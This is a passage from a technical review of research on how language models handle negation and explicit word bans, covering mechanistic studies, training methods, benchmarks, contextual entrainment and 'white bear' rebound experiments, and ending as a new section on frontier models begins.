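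The evidence for the three steps is uneven, and it is thin for the category heads. Removing one of them made the original answer more likely and the alternative less likely, which fits suppression of the original answer at least as well as support for the whole category. The neurons also do more than promote alternatives. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, "Paris" gained on "Madrid" because both became less likely and "Madrid" fell further. The probability of the original answer fell by a factor of nearly 4,000, and the probability of the alternative fell by a factor of about three.

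The account also fits some models better than others. Gemma 3 4B gave results similar to those of Gemma 3 12B. Removing the signal at layer 24 made almost no difference in Llama, where the original answer returned 19.7 percent of the time with the removal and 19.6 percent without it. In Qwen the figure rose only from 1 to 12 percent. Removing the signal at other layers had more effect in both models, but still less than in Gemma 3 12B.

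### A response that is present but too weak

The same changes occur when the model fails. The head in layer 31 reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 38 to 17 percent when the model failed, and from 36 to 9 percent when it succeeded. This difference remained in 150 questions that Gemma 3 12B got right with one form of negation and wrong with another, so it cannot be entirely due to the failed questions being harder.

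If the neurons' response is too weak, strengthening it should help. Yoon and colleagues doubled it on 606 negated questions where the model had repeated its answer, and the model still repeated its answer on 59 percent of them. Doubling the response of random components instead left nearly all the failures. Removing what five attention heads contributed from words like "Spain" did little alone, leaving 95 percent repeated, and combining it with the doubling made almost no further difference. With both changes, the other three models still repeated their answers on 54 to 67 percent of such questions.

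That is good evidence that a stronger response to "not" would prevent many failures, but it does not establish why models still give confident answers. The researchers found no support for the explanation that the model retrieves a confident answer more strongly in the first place. The routes they examined supported the original answer no more in failures than in successes, and in Gemma 3 4B they supported it less. The attention figures also do not rule out the typing-error explanation, since a model that discounted the word "not" would also respond to it weakly.

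*How Language Models Process Negation* attributes errors on negated questions to attention heads in late layers. Zhou and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found that these heads promote the plain question's answer even when the question is negated. They call them *shortcut* heads and trace them to pretraining. Other parts of the same models process the negation correctly, mostly by representing the whole negated phrase, such as "not gas", and to a lesser extent by suppressing the word after "not". Zhou and colleagues report that switching off the late attention greatly improved accuracy on negated questions.

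The two explanations, a weak correction and a strong competitor, could both be true, since either would leave "Madrid" as the most likely answer. Zhou and colleagues took their questions from a controlled set of templates, while Yoon and colleagues took theirs from six varied benchmarks. Neither result shows which cause matters more in commercial models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot examine.

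Both studies make it harder to treat negated questions as a separate test of understanding. A model that answers "Madrid" may have responded to "not" internally, but too weakly to change the output, so the wrong answer does not prove that it misread the negation. The model can make this error for the same reason it uses a likely word that the prompt banned, which is that it doesn't suppress the word enough.

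### Training a stronger response

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training* (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already makes to the model's logits and enlarges it. If $u_{\text{plain}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the logits for the plain and negated questions, the training target is

$$\tilde{u} = u_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(u_{\text{neg}} - u_{\text{plain}})$$

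With $\beta = 1$, the target matches what the model already does. The method picks the smallest $\beta$, starting from 1 and capped at 20, at which another answer leads the original by as much as the original led on the plain question.

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 on the plain question and "Paris" has 6, a lead of 4. Negating the question lowers "Madrid" to 8 and raises "Paris" to 7, so "Madrid" is still ahead. The training target is for "Paris" to lead by 4 instead, which requires a change about 2.7 times as large and puts "Madrid" at 4.7 and "Paris" at 8.7. If "Paris" had started at 9, the ordinary change would have put it ahead by 2, more than the original lead of 1, so the change would not be scaled up. The correction is therefore larger when the model is more confident in its original answer. A second part of the training objective penalises changes to the model's answers on plain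 questions.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training only lowered the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one.

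| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five | Right kind of answer, other five | Variety of answers, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 86.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 73.6 |

All four methods stopped most of the repetition, but three had serious side effects. After unlikelihood training or DPO, the model often gave the wrong kind of answer. After supervised fine-tuning, a single answer made up 92 percent of the replies to a typical group of PopQA questions. That model had learned to give the same answer whenever a question contained a negation, which fails when the question rules out that answer. Only ALiT avoided both problems, and it transferred to five benchmarks not used in training.

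The researchers also split the results by whether the original answer was the model's preferred answer. ALiT's change rates were 40 percent for matching answers and 67 percent for the rest. Combining these two groups could not produce the 85 or 97 percent reported in the main results, so the breakdown must use a different calculation, which the paper does not describe.

The model scored 80.2 percent on IFEval before ALiT and 80.4 percent after. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, so the training evidently did not harm instruction following in general. The researchers did not test whether it makes a model better at obeying prohibitions.

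### Where "not" applies

A model can get a negation wrong by ignoring the "not" and answering "Madrid", or by applying the "not" to the wrong part of the sentence. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2026) tests for the second error. It gives a model a sentence and four rewritten versions, and the model must pick the one that is true exactly when the original is false.

Take the sentence "He submitted the report and attended the meeting." It is false if he failed to do either thing, so the correct negation is "He did not submit the report or he did not attend the meeting." So and colleagues define negation for longer sentences with rules of this kind, which they apply repeatedly until only simple statements remain:

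| Original | Negation |
|---|---|
| P and Q | not P, or not Q |
| P or Q | not P, and not Q |
| If P, then Q | P, and not Q |

Of the three wrong options, one negates only part of the original sentence, as in "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting." It contains the word "not", so a model that only looks for that word would tend to choose it. Another contradicts the original without being its negation. "An individual was born in Italy" contradicts "An individual was born in France", but both are false if the person was born in Spain. The third paraphrases the original. The sentences, most of them long, come from Wikipedia summaries and a fact-checking dataset.

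This design avoids two weaknesses of the Madrid questions. The task is explicitly about negation, so the negation can't reasonably be read as a typing error. The correct option is also listed, and a model can choose it without suppressing a well-known fact. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) summarises the benchmark as finding that models often react to surface cues instead of reversing the truth of the sentence.

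Some wrong answers on the benchmark may result from unfamiliarity with its technical definition of "standard negation". Under that definition, "She is unhappy" does not negate "She is happy", since a person can be neither. The negation of "If it rains, the match is off" is "It rains and the match is on", which many people would not think of.

Misreading the scope of a negation could matter for real instructions. "Do not publish the report and notify the client" might forbid both actions, or forbid publishing and require the notification. A model that picks the wrong reading will break the rule. Clearer wording would fix this problem.

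### Sixteen models and fourteen dilemmas

A 2026 audit of moral judgements produced alarming figures about negation. Elkins and Chun presented 16 models with 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, such as "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery."

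The first version of the paper reported that open-source models endorse prohibited actions 24 percent of the time without negation, 77 percent under simple negation, and 100 percent under compound negation. News coverage repeated these figures. Quantum Zeitgeist's *LLMs Fail Negation 317%* based its headline on the increase from 24 to 100 percent and presented the result as a weakness in how models interpret prohibitions.

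The 24, 77 and 100 percent figures come from just four models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini 3.8B. All are small, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. The 77 and 100 percent figures are also indirect. The audit counted agreement with "should" as endorsing the action, and it counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing it too. Working backwards from the published rates shows what the four models actually replied:

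| Proposal | Replied "disagree" | Counted as endorsing the action |
|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 76% | 24% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 77% |
| They should reach the goal even if it means they must do it | 69% | 31% |
| They should not reach the goal if it means they must do it | 100% | 100% |

The small models mostly answered "disagree", whatever the proposal was. A model that rejected robbery but ignored "not" would produce this pattern, because it would treat "They should not rob the store" as a proposal to rob it. So would a model that responded negatively to the whole scenario, or one biased toward the word "disagree". None of these explanations involves treating a ban as permission to rob.

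Someone can reject both "They should do it" and "They should not do it" without contradiction if they think the action is permissible but not obligatory. That view is hard to hold about robbing a store, but reasonable for some of the other dilemmas, such as whether a parent in poverty should take a well-paid job in weapons manufacturing.

In the revised version, Elkins and Chun checked the agree-or-disagree measure against human readings of the models' replies and found that it over-counted endorsement by 38 percent. For the proposals with compound negation, 46 percent of the supposed endorsements came with reasoning that opposed the action or refused to judge it. By the human coding, models endorsed the action in 32 to 36 percent of replies to negated proposals. The rate was nearly the same for the small open models as for the American and Chinese commercial ones, so the large gap between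 the groups had come mostly from the scoring.

The prompt contributed to the confusion by requiring each reply to state the decision before the reasoning. In 13 percent of the replies that people coded, the reasoning contradicted the decision.

The revised paper also withdraws its claim of a link between unstable opinions and broken instructions. A model that disagrees with a proposal about what a repairman should do has not disobeyed an instruction. Elkins and Chun now call the link "a hypothesis this study motivates but does not test". Their certification scheme for models is now a rough guide to when an organisation should have a person check a model's judgements.

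What remains is a finding about unstable opinions. The audit's *Negation Sensitivity Index* is the highest endorsement rate across the four wordings minus the lowest:

$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

A score of 0 means that wording made no difference, and 1 means that the endorsement rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the wordings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18 in the revised version, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, so the instability is not confined to small models. However, a model that always replied "agree" or always replied "disagree" would also score 1, while a model that answered at random would score close to 0, because its endorsement rate would be near 50 percent under every wording. Small samples also bias the index upwards, because chance alone creates some distance between the highest and lowest of four rates. Correcting for this bias lowers Gemini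 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07.

The audit directly compared one model, Grok 4.1, with and without reasoning. The model scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. One comparison is limited evidence, but the direction of the change matches the effect of worked reasoning on NeQA.

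## Words mentioned in a prompt become more likely

The instruction "Do not use the word Paris" puts "Paris" into the model's input. Language models tend to give a higher probability to words that are already in their input, so naming the banned word may partly counteract the ban.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this tendency *contextual entrainment*. They took questions with known answers, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and put a short text in front of each one. The text was of one of four kinds:

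- **Related:** a true statement of the same type, such as "On the inside, bananas are white."
- **Irrelevant:** a true statement about something else, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- **Random:** a single unconnected word, such as "Promotion".
- **Counterfactual:** a false statement, such as "On the inside, bananas are green."

The researchers then measured how likely the model was to continue with the word from the added text ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green"), with and without that text. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The mentioned word became more likely in every model and with every kind of text. Its probability without the added text was typically between 0.00001 and 0.001, and adding the text could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

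The results for random words are the most relevant to prohibitions. The word "Promotion" provides no information about mangoes, so its probability rises only because it appeared in the prompt. Induction heads copy by continuing a sequence that appeared earlier, but entrainment does not require such a sequence.

Niu and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. For each type of question, they searched for the smallest set of heads whose removal would put the correct answer back in the lead. These sets contained roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's 1,024 heads, with 36 in the set for questions about capital cities. Naming a wrong city in the prompt normally raised its rank among the likely next tokens from about 1,757th to about 38th. With the 36 heads switched off, the city rose only to about 1,290th, and the model's other abilities barely declined.

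These experiments measured only how much mentioning a word raises its probability. None of the added texts prohibited anything, so the results don't show how much the meaning of a prohibition lowers that probability.

### When a hundredfold rise matters

If a word's probability rises a hundredfold from 0.00001, it is still only 0.001, so the word would be picked about once in a thousand random draws. In the questions about capitals, the correct city remained the most likely answer even after the text had named a wrong one.

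The same increase in odds can change the output if the word was already fairly likely. Multiplying a word's odds by ten raises its probability from 0.00001 to only 0.0001, but from 0.10 to 0.53. The experiments do not establish that the odds of likely and unlikely words rise by the same factor. Still, Niu and colleagues' results vary as this arithmetic suggests. After a distracting text, the correct answer led the mentioned word by an average of 7.7 logits for capital cities, but by only 1.0 for the inside colours of fruit, where there are few plausible answers.

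Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the measurements on seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average results in logits. Each false statement was about the same fact as the prompt that followed it, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before "The capital of Germany is".

| Added text | Rise of the mentioned word, smallest model | Rise of the mentioned word, largest model | Lead of the correct answer without the text, largest model | Lead with the text, largest model |
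|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | 4.93 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | 10.40 | 5.96 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | 10.42 | 8.24 |
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.03 |

In the largest model, irrelevant statements gave the mentioned word the biggest boost, but those words were so unlikely to begin with that the correct answer was still nearly 400 times as likely. False statements gave half the boost, but left the correct answer less than three times as likely as the mentioned word. In the smallest model, false statements made the wrong answer more likely than the correct one.

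The effect of model size depends on the kind of text. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost to random words more than doubled, while the boost from false statements fell to a quarter of its original size. A second family of models, Pythia, showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more readily but are also better at discounting statements that conflict with what they have learned. It is hard to tell which trend a ban would follow, since "Do not mention Munich" is neither a random word nor a claim that could be false. The models are also small by current standards and had no instruction training.

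An unlikely word can still appear given enough chances. If a word had a probability of 0.001 at each of 500 positions in a reply, it would appear at least once in 39 percent of replies. At 0.00001, the figure would be 0.5 percent. These figures exaggerate the risk, because a given word wouldn't fit at most positions in a sentence, and Niu and colleagues measured only the first token after the question. A company that serves millions of replies a day may still see a few such failures.

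People usually ban words that the model is already likely to produce. Someone asking for the colour of a mango, for example, would have little reason to ban "Promotion". Because banned words are usually likely already, even a modest boost from mentioning them can matter.

### Whole sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the test from single words to sentences, using 26 models. The researchers might put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measure how much more likely the model became to reply with that sentence. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probability of each token in the repeated sentence rose about 7.5-fold on average.

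This measure includes copying by induction heads as well as entrainment. Once a reply has begun with "Paris is part of", induction heads will make "France" more likely because it followed those words earlier. The distinction may not matter much for bans, because a model that starts to quote its rule will probably finish the quotation, including the forbidden word.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely, so their study shows changes in actual output. Average accuracy on factual questions was 74 percent with no added text, 56 percent after a true statement about something else, and 47 percent after a false statement about the subject of the question. Instruction training reduced the drop in accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop across the kinds of added text was 32 percentage points before this training and 10 after it.

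The boost to repeated sentences generally shrank slightly as models grew. In the Qwen3 family, the rise in log probability per token for opinion statements fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion, but the boost for false factual statements grew a little with size. That is the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found for single words, so the effect of scale remains unsettled.

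Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of question. Liu and Chu later identified a set, 2 to 4 percent of the heads in each model, that contributed to the effect across many types. Switching off this set roughly halved the effect and lowered accuracy on questions with no added text by about two percentage points. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not change the effect.

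### The white bear

Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. In the classic experiment, reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The participants could not suppress the thought. When they were then free to think about the bear for another five minutes, they did so more often than people who had been told to think about it from the start. This later increase, known as *rebound*, does not always appear. In *Suppression of Negative and Neutral Thoughts*, which compared thoughts about white bears with troubling personal thoughts, the white bear thoughts declined throughout the experiment.

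Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested for rebound in nine openly available models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They generated 5,000 prompts from a template with a topic, a ban and up to 1,024 tokens of further text, called the *distractor*. One prompt asked for a text about farm animals, banned any mention of sheep, and ended with an on-topic distractor, "Cows and pigs are often raised for food." Other distractors were grammatical filler with little content or restated what the prompt had already said. The researchers then measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word.

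The researchers expected the ban to have the least influence after the longest distractors, so they used the word's average log probability after the longest 5 percent as a baseline. They defined rebound as the number of bits by which the word's log probability exceeded this baseline, where each bit is a doubling of the probability. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, rebound peaked at about 13 bits with on-topic distractors, making the forbidden word about 9,000 times as likely as at the baseline. Most of the other models had higher peaks, but gpt-oss-20b showed little rebound.

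These numbers do not establish that the bans backfired. The baseline prompts contain the same ban much further back, so the measure compares a recent ban with a distant one. A word could become more likely soon after it is mentioned even if the prompt had not forbidden it. The distractor also changes which words fit next. Testing for a backfire requires a comparison with the same prompt without the ban. Mann and colleagues created such prompts and defined a score for the comparison, but they did not publish the scores.

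The effect of the distractors is also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary states that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but in the detailed results rebound almost always fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractor lengths. The summary of the later conference version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* omits this claim. Both versions report that on-topic distractors caused the strongest rebound and that repetition helped suppression. Summed over all lengths, however, rebound was strongest with on-topic distractors in only five of the nine models.

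At least five of the models had only been pretrained, so nobody had trained them to obey prohibitions. The study also measured probabilities without generating any replies.

The study switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. About 27 percent had been raising the forbidden word's probability, 30 percent had been lowering it, and the rest had little effect. Heads in the early layers mostly lowered it, and the heads that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. This fits the idea that a prohibition can prime a word and suppress it at the same time.

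### Traces of a forbidden concept

A model might avoid a forbidden word and still represent the concept internally. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether a concept is present. The study used 136 prompts about 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, with five versions of each prompt. For "Describe an arctic environment", the versions were the prompt alone, a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning one, a ban on mentioning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

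In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, probes applied to the words associated with the concept gave an average score of 0.26 for the bare prompt, 0.85 for the ban and 0.87 for the request. Bans that only described the concept left a weaker but still clear trace of it in Llama and in two other models.

A probe that reads the model's processing of the prompt should be able to find a forbidden concept, because the prompt names or describes it. The model may also need to represent the concept in order to avoid it. If forbidding a concept made it more prominent than requesting it, the probe's score would be higher for the ban than for the request. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for this stronger effect and did not find it consistently.

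The concept appeared in 48 percent of the models' replies to the request, 10 percent of replies to the bare prompt, and none of the replies under the ban. The last figure is zero because the researchers removed replies that broke the ban before the analysis. Of 408 replies, 375 remained. If all 33 missing replies were violations, the ban failed 8 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 10 percent for the bare prompt.

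The remaining replies were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the bare prompt were, with similarity scores of 0.285 and 0.273. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as the concept leaking into the text. For example, a description of a kitchen without knives might mention chopping boards. However, replies under the unrelated ban were closer still, at 0.297. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the other groups still included replies that named the concept.

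The comparison with people holds only loosely. An instruction to avoid something has to mention it, whether the instruction is for a person or a model. But Wegner and colleagues found rebound after the ban had ended, and they compared it with people who had been thinking about the bear all along. Neither study of models ran the equivalent test, which would lift the ban partway through a conversation and compare the result with a conversation that had invited the topic from the start. Entrainment also occurs without any attempt at suppression, since a random word is enough to cause it. Niu and colleagues explicitly reject any implication that the effect resembles human cognition.

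### Do people's bans produce more violations?

A word can be more likely under a ban than in a prompt that never mentions it, and still appear in very few replies. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) counted forbidden words in finished text, with and without a ban, using 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo. A player must get others to guess a word by describing it without using the five forbidden words on the card. These are usually the most obvious clues, so a model is likely to use them when they aren't banned.

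Only 34 percent of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules of the game when the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, compared with 91 percent when the prompt listed and banned them. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched off, the ban raised compliance from 25 to 72 percent. With reasoning switched on, compliance under the ban reached 97 percent. Listing the five words and banning them thus greatly reduced their use. Entrainment may also have made the words more likely, but the meaning of the ban had a stronger effect.

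The experiment leaves open whether a ban that didn't name the words would have worked even better. In the closest comparison, the prompt contained no ban and did not mention the forbidden concepts. Instead, the researchers altered Gemma's internal state to steer it away from them, and 56 percent of descriptions complied, compared with 91 percent under the explicit ban. The lower rate may be due more to the steering method than to leaving the words unnamed.

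Naming a forbidden word can make it more likely in some cases even if bans help on average. Rana examined bans that had failed and found that just over a quarter had raised the word's probability.

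## Forbidding a single word

Rana measured the net effect of priming and suppression by running 2,500 short questions with and without a ban on the expected answer and comparing the forbidden word's probability. The figures below come from the second version of Rana's paper, for which Rana reran every experiment with corrected code. The first version contained errors in the measure of base tendency, the logit lens, the patching test and several other places.

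### 2,500 questions with one expected answer

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each prompt had a blank that one word fits best, such as "Spill the ___", where the expected word is "beans". The prompts fell into five equal groups: idioms, facts, common sense, creative prompts with one natural ending, and surreal or counterfactual sentences. Another model, GPT-6-luna, answered every candidate prompt without seeing the expected word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

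One version of each prompt consisted of the instruction "Answer with exactly one English word" followed by the question. The other version added "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer." Rana drew 16 random answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all. Rana also recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. A ban counts as failed below if that answer contained the forbidden word.

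Rana calls the base tendency, $P_0$, "semantic pressure" and measures it as the probability that, without the ban, the answer's first word is the forbidden word. The calculation adds up the different ways of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v) \, P(\text{word ends} \mid v)$$

$P(v)$ is the probability of one written form, and the second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". Rana tried to spread the prompts evenly over the range of $P_0$, but the model rarely gave intermediate probabilities. 1,004 prompts had a $P_0$ below 0.2, and 903 had a $P_0$ of at least 0.8.

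### How violations rise with the base tendency

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the 40,000 answers:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For a word with a $P_0$ of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.674, which $\sigma$ converts into a violation rate of 6.5 percent. For a $P_0$ of 0.9, the sum is −0.466 and the rate is 38.6 percent. The table compares the curve's value at the midpoint of each range with the rate Rana observed.

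| Base tendency | Prompts | Curve at the middle of the range | Observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 38.6% | 43.9% |

The mismatch in the first and last rows is probably because most words there had probabilities close to 0, where the curve gives 5 percent, or close to 1, where it gives 45 percent. Even when the model had been almost certain to use a word, banning it worked more often than not.

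The curve describes averages well but individual prompts poorly. In the highest range, the ban succeeded on 465 prompts and failed on 438, although the words had been about equally likely without it. It lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 where it succeeded and 0.19 where it failed. Part of that gap arises because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word appeared, and a word appears only if its probability stays high. If the probabilities under the ban had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same sorting would have produced reductions of roughly 0.7 and 0.2. Sorting alone could therefore account for the reduction in the failures, but not for the near-total suppression in the successes. The amount a ban takes off a word's logit evidently varies greatly between prompts where the word was about equally likely beforehand, and is not fixed as the invented example with "Paris"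 assumed.

### What the ban did when it failed

Rana grouped the 624 failures by how the ban had changed the word's probability, and measured how common the same changes were among the 1,876 successes.

| Effect on the word's probability | Failed bans | Successful bans |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 32.9% | 33.1% |

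The largest group of failures, at 39.9 percent, fits the description of suppression that is real but too weak. The last row is nearly the same for failures and successes, but for different reasons. Half of the successful bans concerned words with a base tendency below 0.2, which left little to lower. Most of the words in the failures were very likely to begin with, and they stayed that way when the ban barely changed their probability.

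The clearest rises occurred among unlikely words. In the lowest range of $P_0$, only 62 bans failed, but these raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Contextual entrainment, the boost that any mentioned word receives, could account for this. The ban may also have revealed the answer, as "Do not use the word Ljubljana" could in a question about the capital of Slovenia. GPT-6-luna had picked the expected word as the best answer to each question, but Qwen had given it a low probability, so in some cases Qwen may have been unable to produce the answer until the ban named it.

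Any added sentence shifts a model's probabilities a little, and a word that starts near zero can hardly move except upwards. Rana could have tested for this simpler explanation by banning an unrelated word, as Ramnauth and Scassellati did. The figure of 27.2 percent also counts every rise, however small. When Rana ran the same prompts in different batches, rounding alone changed the probabilities by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18, so some of the smaller rises may be noise.

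### The contest in the last layers

To find where failed and successful bans diverge, Rana compared prompts in the highest range of $P_0$. With the layers numbered from 0 to 27, the logit lens shows almost no sign of the forbidden word up to layer 21. After that its probability climbs in both groups. In the successes it peaks around layer 25 and then drops to 0.22, while in the failures it keeps climbing to 0.86. (These figures cover only the word's first token, which other words may share.)

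Rana then split the word's final logit into the amounts contributed by each component of the network. In the last layer, feed-forward networks raised the logit by 12.4 in the failures and 9.7 in the successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. The difference between failure and success therefore came mostly from the feed-forward networks.

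The two differences add up to about 3.2 logits, enough to multiply the word's odds by 24 if the competing words had the same logits in both groups. This method doesn't measure the competing words, and it counts only what each component adds directly. A feed-forward network responds to what attention has already brought to its position, so its weaker push in the successes may itself result from attention in earlier layers.

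Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts to test whether these layers carry the ban's effect. One layer at a time, Rana replaced the banned run's internal state at the position where the answer begins with the state from the run without the ban. Replacing it at layers 0 to 17 changed nothing, since later layers can still access the ban from its place in the prompt.

For successful bans, the copied state raised the word's probability by 0.02 to 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 at layer 26, and by 0.38 at layer 27. The effect at layer 27 was bound to be large because no computation follows the final layer, so copying in the state from the run without the ban reproduces that run's output. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative. After Rana replaced the state there, the last two layers could still suppress the word almost as well as before, so most of the suppression seems to take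 place in them.

For failed bans, the copied state lowered the word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. This suggests that the ban had already boosted the word by that point. But Rana chose equal numbers of failures from the five ranges of $P_0$, although 70 percent of all failures were in the highest range. In that range, even failed bans lowered the word's probability on average, so the patched sample makes priming look more typical of failures than it is.

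### Why attention to the word does not predict failure

Qwen paid more attention to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 89.6 percent of its failures, but also in 92.6 percent of its successes. In the highest range of $P_0$, the forbidden word received about 1.1 percent of the attention in failures and 1.2 percent in successes, and "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both. The first version of the paper did not compare failures with successes, so it could not show that this supposed sign of failure was about as common when the ban worked.

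An attention weight measures how strongly one position draws on another, not what the network does with the information. Drawing on the forbidden word can help suppress it, and Mann and colleagues cite earlier work that found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that does this. Averages can also hide differences between heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a ban on a concept drew slightly less attention to its name than a request to mention it, but some heads in the middle layers paid more attention to the name under the ban. Rana averaged over all heads and did not test them individually.

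### A question with no good permitted answer

These results all come from one small model, and the task made the ban unusually hard to obey. In Rana's opening example, a model can avoid "Paris" by writing "the city on the Seine", but the experiment's prompts required a single word. The only word that correctly completes "Spill the ___" is the forbidden one. The model could not both answer correctly and obey the ban, and it may sometimes have put the correct answer first.

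This would count as another aim in the broad sense, and it would look much like weak suppression. The conflict is also worst for the words the model was most likely to produce without the ban, because when a word is near-certain, usually nothing else fits. Part of the rise from 5 to 44 percent may therefore reflect the lack of an acceptable alternative. Rana infers that the model understood the bans because they often lowered the word's probability, but did not separately ask it whether a given answer would break the rule.

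### Taboo cards

The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues largely avoids this conflict, because the model could describe the target word in up to 30 words of its choice. Each prompt listed the card's forbidden words and also banned words with the same root. A description complied if it avoided the listed words, words with the same root, and the target word itself. The table gives the percentage results for the same 194 cards with and without the ban.

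| Model | Complied, no ban | Complied, ban | Used a listed word, no ban | Used a listed word, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 52.1 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 16.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 45.9 | 1.0 |

Gemma 3 4B used a listed word on about half of the cards without a ban, and on only five cards with one. It is smaller than Rana's model, so size cannot explain why Rana's bans failed so much more often. A more likely reason is that Gemma could describe things in other ways, although the models, languages and prompts also differed.

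Despite the ban, gpt-oss-20b used a listed word on 16 percent of the cards without reasoning, but on only 1 percent, or two cards, when it reasoned first. A model that reasons can draft a description and check it against the list before answering.

Two details of the setup may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Candussio and colleagues applied a *repetition penalty* only in the runs with reasoning, to stop the model from getting stuck in loops. This penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In common software, that includes tokens in the prompt, where the ban listed the forbidden words, so the penalty itself may have suppressed some of them. In the runs without reasoning, the researchers forced a model trained to reason to begin its final answer immediately. A model trained to answer directly might do better than 72 percent, as Gemma did.

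When eight volunteers described cards themselves, 82 percent of their spontaneous descriptions complied, compared with 98 percent of those they had time to think about, so Gemma's 91 percent is within the human range. Nearly all the volunteers' violations were words that shared a root with a listed word. But other volunteers guessed the target from 85 percent of the carefully written human descriptions and from only 23 percent of those that models wrote under the ban. Models can obey a ban by being vague, and a compliance rate does not measure this.

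Software can also block the forbidden words by setting their probabilities to zero. This eliminated verbatim violations for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. However, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning then gave away the target word in 17.5 percent of its descriptions, compared with 3.1 percent when the prompt contained the ban. The target word was not explicitly forbidden, and with the usual clues blocked, it may have been the most likely word left.

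### Word bans on frontier models

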